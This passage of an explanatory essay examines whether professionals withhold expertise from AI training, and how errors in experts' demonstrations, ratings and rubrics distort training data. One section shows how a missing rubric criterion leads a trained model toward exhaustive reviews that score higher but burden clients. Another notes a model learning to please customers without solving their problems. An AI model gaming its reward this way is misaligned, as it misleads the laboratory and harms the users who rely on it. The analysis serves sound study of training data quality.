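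An employer that records an employee's work once again fills all three roles, much as it would have in 1985. It pays her, owns the recordings and decides whether it still needs her. But an expert in 1985 knew when the knowledge engineer was in the room and could choose what to mention. A lawyer who corrects an AI assistant's draft is trying to get a contract signed, and she may not know whether anyone will use her correction to train the next version.

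## Whether professionals hold knowledge back from AI

A lawyer has no reason to withhold corrections for fear of training a model if she doesn't know they may be used that way. The economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li tested what happens when workers find out. Their experiment provides the best direct evidence so far, partly because it offered participants real payment as well as asking what they would do.

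### The two videos

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific and randomly assigned each to watch one of two animated videos, about two minutes long. Both videos described AI that handles customer calls, files expense reports and makes slides. The control video didn't explain where these abilities came from. The other explained that AI can learn them from recordings of people at work, and that a model can keep using someone's expertise after they leave the job. Because the assignment was random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the explanation.

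The researchers repeated the test with 971 people for a draft dated March 2026. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, they offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the control group. With about 485 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. Those who had learned about AI training were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

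The 2025 draft found a much smaller effect, in percentage points, on a similar choice. Its researchers asked for permission to use the day's answers to develop AI, without mentioning payment. About 5 percent of the control group refused, compared with 8 percent of those given the explanation, a difference that was only marginally significant. The explanation raised refusals by around 60 percent in both versions, but the control group's refusal rate was much lower in the draft. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend heavily on what people are asked to hand over and how they are asked, and neither version gives a good estimate of how many employees would refuse an employer.

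Most of the other answers in the 2025 draft were statements of intention, which cost participants nothing.

| What participants refused or were unwilling to give | Control video | AI-training video | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past survey data, for $10 (2026 draft) | 25% | 41% | Real choice |
| That day's survey data (2025 draft) | 5% | 8% | Real choice |
| A recorded demonstration of their work | 12% | 15% | Intention |
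| Detailed documentation of their work | 10% | 14% | Intention |
| Additional monitoring | 20% | 24% | Intention |
| Work-related messages in personal accounts | 18% | 24% | Intention |
| Work-related prompts in personal AI accounts | 18% | 24% | Intention |

Stated refusals rose by about a third overall, though the increase for recorded demonstrations could easily have been chance. Even after the AI-training video, no more than a quarter of participants said they would refuse any particular item. More than 80 percent said they knew things about dealing with clients that their company had not written down, so most did believe they had something to withhold.

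The real choices and the intentions also concern different jobs. The intentions were about a participant's main employer, while the payment was for data from survey-taking, a sideline that AI could also take over, since companies are building models that imitate survey respondents. Survey answers contain much less expertise than a lawyer's contract reviews, and some people may have refused to sell their answers to protect their privacy. The experiment is good evidence that learning about AI training makes people less willing to supply data, but weaker evidence that professionals would leave a particular rule out of an account of their work.

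### Two lawyers and one assistant

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why a sensible worker might hold back knowledge. In the model, one firm employs several workers over two periods. In each period, the firm bargains with every worker over pay, and then the workers decide how much of their knowledge to use. The firm can't write a contract that requires particular knowledge, because it doesn't yet know what each worker knows. It also can't commit in the first period to what it will pay in the second.

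Records of the first period's work train an AI. The firm can use this AI in the second period if it fails to agree with a worker, either alone or with a less skilled employee. A worker can then bargain only over what she adds beyond the AI:

second-period pay = bargaining share × (worker's output − AI's output in the same job)

If the AI's output is higher, her pay in the model is zero.

Suppose two contract lawyers at the same company each do work worth $100,000 a year, and each bargains for half of that value. The company trains an AI assistant on their files. In each job, the assistant can do work worth $120,000 if it has both lawyers' files, $80,000 if it has only one lawyer's, and nothing if it has neither. The outcome in the second period then depends on who controls the files.

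| Who controls the files | Total output | Pay of each lawyer | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains an assistant | $200,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| The company | $240,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Each lawyer separately | $240,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| Both lawyers jointly | $240,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

If the company owns the files, a lawyer who quits leaves behind an AI assistant that does her job better than she did, so she has nothing to bargain with.

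If each lawyer owns her own files, a lawyer who leaves takes hers with her. The assistant, trained only on her colleague's files, produces $80,000 in her old job. Her colleague works better without the assistant and produces $100,000. The company's output therefore falls from $240,000 to $180,000, which makes her agreement worth $60,000, and she receives half of that, or $30,000. She is better off than under company ownership but worse off than if the assistant had never existed, because her colleague's files make hers less valuable.

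If the lawyers own the files jointly and bargain together, the company loses the full $240,000 when they refuse. They can therefore claim half of it, and both sides gain from the assistant.

Under company ownership, how much a lawyer gains by holding back depends on whether her colleague does the same. Holding back raises her second-period pay from nothing to $10,000 if her colleague shares everything, and from $10,000 to $50,000 if her colleague also holds back. If hiding what she knows costs her the equivalent of $20,000 in effort and risk, she will do whatever she expects her colleague to do. Two identical offices could therefore behave in opposite ways, so it is risky to generalise from one company where everybody cooperated.

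Hiding knowledge also makes the current work worse. In an extreme version of the model, where workers can hide knowledge without penalty and the AI never outperforms them, everybody hides everything, and both the company and its staff end up worse off. The company would do better by convincingly promising not to train an AI on their work.

### Ownership as a remedy

The idea of paying people for data is older than this model. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* proposed treating data from online services as the work of the users who create it, rather than as the property of the companies that collect it, and suggested that a "data labor movement" might help users bargain. Cullen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to employees, whose records could make their jobs less secure.

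After the AI-training video, nearly two thirds of participants in the 2025 draft said they would like to control and sell their own work data, and just under half liked the idea of joint control. But about 70 percent would not give up any pay for either arrangement. Individual control, the more popular policy, leaves both lawyers worse off than they would be without AI.

That result depends on one worker's records being largely able to replace another's. If the lawyers specialise, one lawyer's files might support only $40,000 of work in each job, while both sets together still support $120,000. Under separate ownership, each lawyer would then earn $50,000, the same as without AI. Individual ownership should therefore work best for people whose knowledge nobody else has, such as Thomas Kelly with his dams, and worst for people who do interchangeable work.

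A different weakness of joint ownership is that the company may be able to get an assistant elsewhere. Suppose it can buy one, trained by contractors, that produces $80,000 in each job without any of the lawyers' files. If the lawyers refuse, the company still produces $160,000. The lawyers and the company are then bargaining over only $80,000, and each lawyer receives $20,000 instead of $60,000. In the model, the workers' data is the company's only source of AI, but recruiters now sell training data made by thousands of lawyers. Joint ownership would therefore protect employees mainly to the extent that their work depends on company practices outsiders don't know.

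The zero in the table is also too low. The model assumes that a worker who fails to reach agreement earns nothing, but a real lawyer could look for another job. Her prospects elsewhere would set a minimum for her pay, although that minimum would fall if other companies had similar assistants. Workers would also have to agree on how to divide the proceeds of joint ownership. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the most skilled may resent an equal split with coworkers whose records are worth less.

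American employers generally own what their staff produce at work, and few rules give workers rights over the records of how they produced it. The legal scholar Ajunwa calls the coercive collection of such data for automation "captured capital", and proposes legal ways for workers to seek redress. Employers also have a claim to the data, which Ekelhart and colleagues recognise, and this would make ownership hard to assign in any case.

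Collective bargaining may be more practical than a new kind of property. Cullen and colleagues cite the American actors' union, which in 2023 won a contract stopping studios from using recordings to train AI avatars without consent. A similar contract for office work would be harder to enforce, because a lawyer's way of reading a liability clause is harder to recognise in an AI's output than an actor's face.

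A worker who owns her records might still be paid for them after losing her job, which a job guarantee cannot offer. But Cullen and colleagues only asked people whether they would like a data ownership policy. They did not give some workers ownership and measure whether those workers shared more, so the claim that ownership ends withholding comes from the model.

### Sharing with people and with AI

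Workers who refuse to share their knowledge with AI may be reluctant to share it with anyone, so their refusal may have little to do with AI. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly compared willingness to share with AI and with other people. In June and July 2026, they recruited 61 American professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, and paid each $10 for about an hour.

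Each participant dealt with a simulated problem from their own field. The salespeople, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than a salesperson could authorise. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned these responses into a draft agent skill, which participants could correct. They then decided whether an organisation could keep the material for reuse. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that it would be shared with either human professionals or AI systems.

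Thirty of the 31 people asked to share with other professionals agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but if one more person had agreed to share with AI, the same test would have given p = 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The study supports the view that professionals are warier of AI than of one another, but it can't establish how much warier.

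Participants made a similar choice about what the researchers described as an actual public repository, and the results were broadly consistent. This makes it less likely that they were just giving an opinion about an imaginary company. But the tasks were still simulated, and an hour's answers about an invented customer are much less valuable than the contacts and judgement built up over a career. Participants were also free to refuse, with no manager who might remember it.

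Their reasons are consistent with displacement being a factor, but don't show that it was the main one. Five people in the AI group mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, rating this 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.10 in the other group. But 4.07 is close to the midpoint, so on average they were unsure rather than alarmed. The most common worry in both groups was that someone would apply their knowledge without understanding the circumstances it came from.

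People who agreed to share sometimes kept part of the material back. In the AI group, 87 percent of those who agreed released their written reasoning, and 65 percent released their conversations with colleagues. The pattern was similar among those sharing with people. Participants explained that conversations were personal, unpredictable and easy to take out of context. A promise of continued employment would not address these reasons for withholding.

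When Song and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to contribute, the AI group put more weight than the other group on receiving credit and on being able to correct or withdraw their material later. Protection against replacement appealed to both groups, with no significant difference. Credit would not suit everyone, because some participants preferred to remain anonymous. Withdrawal is also difficult, because a company can't easily remove material once it has trained a model on it.

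### When nobody asks

Most employees don't get such a choice. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 90 percent of American firms that collected monitoring data on their workers said the workers could not opt out. Meta's recording programme shows what can happen when staff learn that their employer wants such data for AI.

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks. The company said its agents needed real examples of how people use computers, and that it would not use the data for anything else. After weeks of objections and a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, Meta told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a BBC report relayed in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026).

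Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme because, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026), sensitive data had become visible to the entire company. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended in mid-September and mentioned both the protests and the leak. The protests can explain the concessions at the start of June better than they can the suspension.

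The petition shows that many workers will openly oppose the recording of their work, although 1,500 people are a small part of Meta's workforce. It doesn't show how many signed because they feared for their jobs and how many because they disliked being watched. The leak later gave them good reason to worry about privacy, regardless of what happened to their jobs. The petition also doesn't show that anyone worked differently while the software was running.

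An employee who pauses the recording leaves a gap that the company can see, unlike an expert who leaves an exception out of an interview. If people paused mainly while reading personal messages, Meta would have lost little useful data. If they paused before their most skilled work, the model would have learned mostly from routine tasks. Meta could not have told these cases apart from the length of the gaps alone.

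Other systems can use material that already exists, such as COLLEAGUE.SKILL, which Tianyi Zhou and colleagues described in a 2026 paper. Song and colleagues explain that it uses a person's workplace materials, such as messages and documents, to produce an agent skill containing that person's practices and rules of thumb. Nobody has to interview the worker, who may have written the materials years before anyone thought of using them this way.

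To hold knowledge back, the worker would have to keep it out of ordinary work rather than out of an interview, for example by giving advice by phone instead of in writing. This slows daily work and may annoy colleagues, so people probably do it less often than they would refuse a direct request. It also means coworkers can no longer look up the answer.

### Contractors' reasons

Neither experiment tested contractor experts such as the lawyers who write rubrics for AI laboratories. Participants in Cullen and colleagues' study come closest, because they sell survey answers by the task and might lose that work to AI. The study suggests several reasons why contractors would behave differently from incumbents.

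Contractors have chosen the work, so recruiters don't see applications from anyone put off by learning about AI training. A laboratory could therefore find its experts candid and cooperative even if a large share of the profession did not want to take part. Expertech's volunteers gave a similarly favourable impression in the 1980s.

High pay may persuade some reluctant people. Forty-one percent of informed survey-takers were unwilling when offered $10, but that is weak evidence of how a lawyer would respond to hundreds of dollars an hour. She could also accept the money and still hold back some of what she knows, so how the recruiter pays her matters as well as how much.

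Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes mathematicians who write problems that a model can't yet solve and then correct its reasoning. They earn nothing for a problem the model quickly gets right, so a mathematician who held back difficult material and offered only easy questions would go unpaid. Other mathematicians must also approve each problem and answer. But the work pays less than the advertised $50 an hour, because half of the tasks are reviews paid at $25. Someone who splits the time evenly earns $37.50 an hour, and less once unpaid attempts are counted. A mathematician who thinks this unfair may stop making an effort, and a recruiter could mistake the result for deliberate withholding.

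Contractors also know that others can replace them. In the 2025 draft's experiment, participants said what they would charge for a 100-minute survey to develop an AI model. Researchers warned a random half that they might use other people's data if the price was too high. In the control group, the average price was $49 without the warning and $37 with it. Among people who had seen the AI-training video, it was $63 without the warning and $42 with it. The video's effect on prices was not statistically significant with or without the warning, but the pattern suggests that people who object to training AI may still do it cheaply if they expect someone else to accept.

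A contractor who believes that refusing changes nothing is often right. In the two-lawyer example, holding back was worth $40,000 a year to a lawyer whose colleague also held back, but only $10,000 if the colleague shared. With thousands of lawyers writing similar rubrics, one lawyer would gain almost nothing by holding back. She can keep her profession's knowledge from the laboratory only if most of her profession joins her, and she has no way to organise that. Fear of displacement therefore gives her a weaker reason to hold back than it gives an incumbent with rare local knowledge, even if both expect AI to take their jobs.

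She may still have other reasons to hold knowledge back. Her duty to clients could prevent her from describing the negotiation that taught her a useful tactic. She might also save her best problems for a later project, since the contract may end when she runs out of questions that the model can't answer. These motives would leave gaps in the training data too, but they call for different remedies. Permission from her client would help with the first, and a longer contract with the second.

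### Refusal and deliberately poor work

A professional who opposes training AI can refuse the job, or accept it and do it badly on purpose. Refusal leaves the laboratory with less data, a loss it knows about. Deliberately poor work can teach the AI model something false, and the laboratory may pay for that work without noticing. Cullen and colleagues treat both hiding knowledge and contaminating data as ways for a worker to contribute less, which is reasonable for studying wages but doesn't capture the different damage they do to an AI model.

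The closest measurement comes from the same researchers' 2025 draft. They asked participants how they would work if their employer monitored them.

| Response to monitoring | Control video | AI-training video |
|---|---|---|
| Work more slowly | 11% | 13% |
| Do work of lower quality | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Use monitored systems less | 18% | 23% |

The video barely changed the share of people who said they would lower the quality of their work. More said they would avoid the monitored systems, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance. This fits the idea that workers would rather hide good work than do bad work, perhaps because they take pride in their work or fear getting caught. But the question was hypothetical, and people may not admit to a researcher that they would cheat an employer.

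Song and colleagues could not have detected deliberate sabotage, because most of their participants didn't realise during the task that the study was about sharing knowledge with AI. Participants decided whether to share only after they had done the work. They could correct or delete what the language model had extracted, but they generally changed little.

Surveys about sabotage give much more dramatic results. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) linked the resistance to fears about pay. Sabotage could mean anything from ignoring a new tool, which teaches it nothing false, to entering false information, so the figure doesn't show what share of professionals corrupt training data.

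In a better test, researchers would pay lawyers to review the same contracts, telling a random half that their reviews will train an AI and the other half that a client will use them. Specialists would grade the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. If the lawyers in the AI group missed more of the problems they had found in earlier work, the researchers could compare what they left out with what they would mention to a trusted colleague. The researchers would also need to check that both groups spent the same amount of time, because people may take less care over work that no client will read.

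## Errors and gaps in expert demonstrations, ratings and rubrics

A lawyer who reviews a contract for a model as carefully as she would for a client can still teach it something false or fail to pass on something she knows. Most of the experts whose questions and ratings researchers have checked since 2025 chose to take part, for pay, prizes or credit, and had no obvious wish to mislead. Their mistakes and omissions are therefore better evidence about distortion and tacit knowledge than about withholding.

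### Skill learned from customer support records

A demonstration can record things that an interviewer would never ask about, such as how a good support agent words an apology or which question she asks the customer first. *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), the customer support study that Ekelhart and colleagues cited, is the best evidence that a model can learn such skills and pass them on. It covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that had learned from successful agents' conversations and suggested replies during chats. About 1,300 agents received it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*.

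Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent. After two months in the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. They also kept some of the improvement when software failures cut off the suggestions, so they had learned something and were not just copying text.

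This is good evidence that a company can transfer skill from records without asking anyone to explain it. It is weaker evidence that the skill was tacit, because the study did not test what the best agents could have explained if asked. Some of the gain may have come from tips they would happily have written down, or from the assistant improving its users' English.

The study was also limited because the company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, and because the researchers could not see what happened to wages or hiring. The assistant helped most with fairly rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared in the records often enough for it to learn from. When the records had too few examples of a topic, it sometimes made no suggestion.

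The best agents worked slightly faster with the assistant, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They followed its suggestions more closely over time, even though this made their work a little worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that if the most skilled agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant may be worse at new problems. The company's records of its best agents' work would increasingly contain the assistant's own advice.

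*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which found a larger problem among top agents but suggests a different cause. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker agents gained most, but among the top fifth, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These top agents used the assistant less than others, so they were probably not relying too much on bad advice. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked well.

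### What a finished example leaves out

An expert's finished work shows what she produced, but it gives much less information about how she found out what to produce. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a request and a finished piece of work, and often reference files.

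The researchers left out tasks that depended on extensive tacit knowledge, private software or communication between people. They also spelled out the context in each request. In one experiment, they cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

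A model trained on such packages learns the last part of a job, which comes after someone has decided what needs doing. An interviewer could at least have asked the expert how she knew which file to open. Forsythe saw a similar loss in the 1980s, when engineers recorded an expert's reasoning but missed the phone calls that came before it.

### Wrong answers from willing experts

Experts also write questions with fixed answers, which laboratories can use to test or train models. One well-known example, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 difficult questions from over a hundred academic subjects. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the chance of co-authorship. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. People with graduate degrees then reviewed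 the questions, but they did not have to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry questions and judged about 29 percent of the answers wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 and gave the answer as oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson and expect it to be a solid. Phan and colleagues then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated expert disagreement at about 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. These problems remained despite an earlier public search for errors.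 After that search, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) announced that the organisers had removed every correctly reported error.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole exam with outside specialists, AI models and a final panel of experts. The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some repairs corrected only notation or the written explanation, and the auditors set aside any question with a serious ambiguity. The nearly three quarters of questions that were repaired or left unsettled therefore did not all have wrong answers.

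The explanations were worse than the answers. Among the questions that failed the first check, more explanations were invalid than valid. In mathematics, biology and medicine, the most common fault was missing information. The exam's contributors left things out even though they could write at their own pace, much as surgeons had left out steps when describing an operation. Laboratories that train models to imitate experts' written reasoning should expect more errors in the reasoning than in the conclusions.

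An auditor can also remove something an expert knew. In one technique, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often the larger model should accept the draft if both were the same model. The contributor answered that the rate would be slightly below 1, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but the contributor may have been describing what engineers see when they run the test.

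The exam's high error rate is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong in general, because the entry rule favoured questions with wrong answers. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong answers. Models solve 80 of the 95 sound questions, so the organisers discard those 80 and keep the other 15. The models almost never give the specialists' wrong answers, so all five faulty questions stay in. Filtering alone has raised the error rate from 5 percent to 25 percent.

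Ordinary exams appear to have far fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and found two wrong answers in the official keys, both in a high school exam. The check covered only questions that at most one model had answered correctly, so it could have missed other errors.

Projects that pay contractors only for tasks the current model fails apply the same filter as Humanity's Last Exam. If a contractor's wrong reference answer gets through, training penalises the model for answering correctly. A simple safeguard is to have contributors write out a full solution, even if nobody else reads it. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a project that collected mathematics questions, several contributors found mistakes in their own questions this way.

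### How often experts agree

Preference comparisons avoid some of these problems because the expert doesn't have to know the right answer or explain how she weighs one quality against another. In the soybean study, stated rules did worst at this kind of weighing. But a comparison can't supply information that neither output contains. If both reviews of the payroll contract miss the data breach, the lawyer's choice between them won't reveal it.

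Experts also disagree about which work is better. For 220 of the GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals in the relevant occupation to rank pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. In a separate check, new experts re-rated cases where GPT-5's work had lost to a human's, and they preferred the model's work in 23 percent of these ratings.

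Experts who agree 71 percent of the time can still produce a fairly reliable majority vote if they disagree because of occasional slips. If each expert has the same chance of choosing the work that most colleagues would prefer, that chance would have to be about 82 percent to produce the observed agreement. A majority vote among three experts would then find the common preference just over 90 percent of the time. If the experts have different standards, a vote only shows which standard is more common.

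HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, provides more evidence about the cause. Physicians decided whether a model's answer met a written criterion, such as whether it told the patient to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had only two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. HealthBench's developers, who measured agreement differently, had reported that physicians agreed 55 to 75 percent of the time. Even 77.5 percent agreement is modest, because 77 percent of all judgements were favourable, and two physicians who each gave favourable judgements at that rate, but at random, would have agreed about 65 percent of the time.

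Most of the variation in the physicians' judgements depended on the particular case, and differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4 percent of it. Excluding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a recruiter would gain little by dismissing people who often disagree with their colleagues.

Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Fuller questions, which helped in the interviews of the 1980s, should therefore help here too, but not by much, because missing information accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation.

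When experts disagree, training can produce a model that almost always follows the majority. Suppose six lawyers in ten prefer a firm review of the payroll contract and four prefer a conciliatory one. A reward model that learns this exactly gives the firm review a score 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60 percent chance that a lawyer will choose it. Training a language model to earn high scores then makes it write firm reviews nearly every time, even though the other four lawyers may have been thinking of clients who needed to stay on good terms with a supplier.

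### Rubrics compared with overall judgement

A rubric records the standards that a preference comparison leaves implicit. It is easier to write than general rules for a whole field because it applies to only one case. Experts can then check one another's criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), specialists in law and finance wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and independent experts agreed that the criteria were valid 93.9 percent of the time. Such a check can catch a bad criterion but not a missing one, because the second expert judges only what the first wrote down.

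*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with overall judgement. A model produced work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or preparing questions for a client interview. Practising lawyers gave the work 1,539 scores using rubrics that other lawyers had written, and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics | What the number means |
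|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 | 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation |
| Individual judgements that favoured the better work | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% is chance |

The comparisons also took less than half as long. The gap looks much larger in the first measure because each task had only three levels of quality and about 50 judgements of each kind, so a modest advantage in each judgement is enough to put three items in the right order almost every time.

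The result depends on what the researchers meant by quality. They varied it by changing the model's instructions, and a lawyer with over 30 years' experience confirmed that the outputs resembled the range of work junior lawyers produce. If the instructions mainly changed things the existing rubrics did not cover, such as judgement about what to emphasise, the rubrics were bound to do badly. This is also a danger in practice because, as Yang and colleagues point out, rubrics can miss qualities that experienced people recognise but find hard to list in advance.

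Other evidence is more favorable to rubrics. *RubricsTree* (2026) broke broad principles for health advice into small yes-or-no questions. An automated grader's agreement with six medical experts then rose from 0.291 to 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preferences.

More detailed rubrics do not always help, however. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting an overall judgement into parts sometimes made automated graders agree less with people, partly because someone has to decide how to add the parts up. Experts can also apply the same rubric differently. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts had a written description of every score but still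 used different assumptions and thresholds.

Rubrics therefore seem to work best where experts can list most of what matters, as in routine health advice. They are riskier where quality depends on proportion and emphasis.

### How a missing criterion becomes a bad habit

The payroll lawyer's rubric gave a review up to ten points for spotting, fixing and explaining the missing exception for data breaches. Suppose she also believes a review should leave unimportant clauses alone, but doesn't write this down because no competent lawyer would send a client 25 objections to a 40-clause contract.

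The model can write two kinds of review. A focused review raises a few important points and identifies the data breach problem in 80 percent of contracts. An exhaustive review contains objections to nearly everything and identifies the problem in 95 percent. For simplicity, assume that a review scores ten if it identifies the problem and zero if it doesn't.

| Kind of review | Average score under her rubric | Average score if she also takes off three points for trivial objections |
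|---|---|---|
| Focused | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Exhaustive | 9.5 | 6.5 |

At first, perhaps one review in ten is exhaustive, and the average score is 8.15. Training makes reviews that score above the average more likely and reviews that score below it less likely. Exhaustive reviews score 1.35 points above the average and focused ones 0.15 below, so the share of exhaustive reviews grows until the model writes little else.

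The average score keeps climbing towards 9.5, so the laboratory sees steady improvement. Meanwhile, a client who uses the model sends the supplier 25 demands. The negotiation drags on, and the supplier may concede a dozen trivial points to keep the limit on data breaches.

Most omissions are less harmful. If the lawyer forgets to mention politeness, and rude reviews score no better than polite ones, training doesn't favor rudeness. An omission is dangerous when the model can score better on a listed criterion by giving up the missing quality. An expert has trouble spotting these omissions in advance because she wrote her criteria with human colleagues in mind, and they don't sacrifice unlisted qualities for a higher score.

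This account follows from how the training works. Yang and colleagues tested rubrics for grading work and did not train models on them, so their results don't show how often such faults occur. Having many lawyers write rubrics may not help much, because the more obvious a criterion seems, the more likely they all are to leave it out.

A better remedy is to show the lawyer two reviews from the partly trained model and ask which she would send. If she prefers the one with the lower score, the laboratory can ask why and add her reason to the rubric. Davis used this method in TEIRESIAS, where a specific wrong conclusion prompted the expert to state a missing rule. Yang and colleagues cite recent research that derives new criteria from comparisons like these during training.

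### Ratings that experts did not write

All these methods assume that the judgement comes from the expert. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. She gave no figure, and a company can count only those it catches, so the true rate is unknown.

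The usual check, comparing a contractor's ratings with those of colleagues, would miss many of these cases. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. In HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed among themselves. A contractor who copied such a grader's answers would therefore agree with colleagues almost as often as they agree with one another.

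Ratings copied from an AI cause harm where the AI and the experts differ. If the AI prefers longer reviews and lawyers don't, for example, the laboratory pays a lawyer's rate for the AI's preference and mistakes it for the lawyer's. Contractors who use the same AI will also agree with one another unusually often, which can make their ratings look more reliable than honest ones.

A contractor who pastes her work into a chatbot is probably saving effort rather than protecting her profession, so a promise about future employment would not stop her. Laboratories could instead include pairs of responses that a common AI grader is known to judge wrongly. An expert who reads the responses should get most of these pairs right, while someone who relies on a chatbot should get them wrong.

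### When the model is better than the expert

Experts lose some of their value as teachers when models catch up with them. In GDPval in 2025, graders rated 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than experienced professionals' work, and models have improved a great deal since. *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, in The Information, reported that experts in some fields have found it much harder to think of tasks that the models fail.

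Demonstrations lose their value first, because a model that imitates work weaker than its own may get worse. Comparisons should remain useful for longer, since people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. They are also quicker. In GDPval, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. But comparisons save no time if the only way to find a subtle error is to redo the work. An expert who can't tell which of two answers is correct may choose the better written one, and training on that choice will improve the model's writing rather than its accuracy.

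Experts set the standard in Humanity's Last Exam, but a model can sometimes answer more accurately than they do. On questions where Zhai and colleagues corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 percent. Part of the increase came from clearer questions, and because the auditors used models to help find errors, some corrections may have favoured the models' answers. Still, under the original answers, the model was marked wrong on many questions it could solve. In the Leipzig project, mathematicians used the models' replies as feedback, often revising their questions and sometimes their answers.

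In mathematics, this need not stop progress, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It can check any number of attempts, including proofs that the person running it couldn't have found. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and checkers confirmed many of the proofs.

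Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. If its assumptions contradict one another, for example, the checker will accept a proof of anything. Reviewing the statement is much less work than grading every proof, but a mistake in that review has the same effect as a missing criterion in a rubric.

The audit of Humanity's Last Exam shows that answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, the auditors judged 60 percent of the answers right and 37 percent wrong, leaving very few undecided. In the humanities and social sciences, they could confirm fewer than 30 percent and left most of the rest undecided. A laboratory can therefore correct its training data in mathematics, but it may not be able to tell which answers need correcting in the humanities and social sciences.

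Real-world results can only partly substitute for a proof checker. Yang and colleagues point out that the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of how good the legal brief is. At Alibaba, the assistant raised customers' ratings on average but did not reduce the share who came back with the same problem within three days. A model trained only on the ratings could learn to please customers without solving more of their problems.

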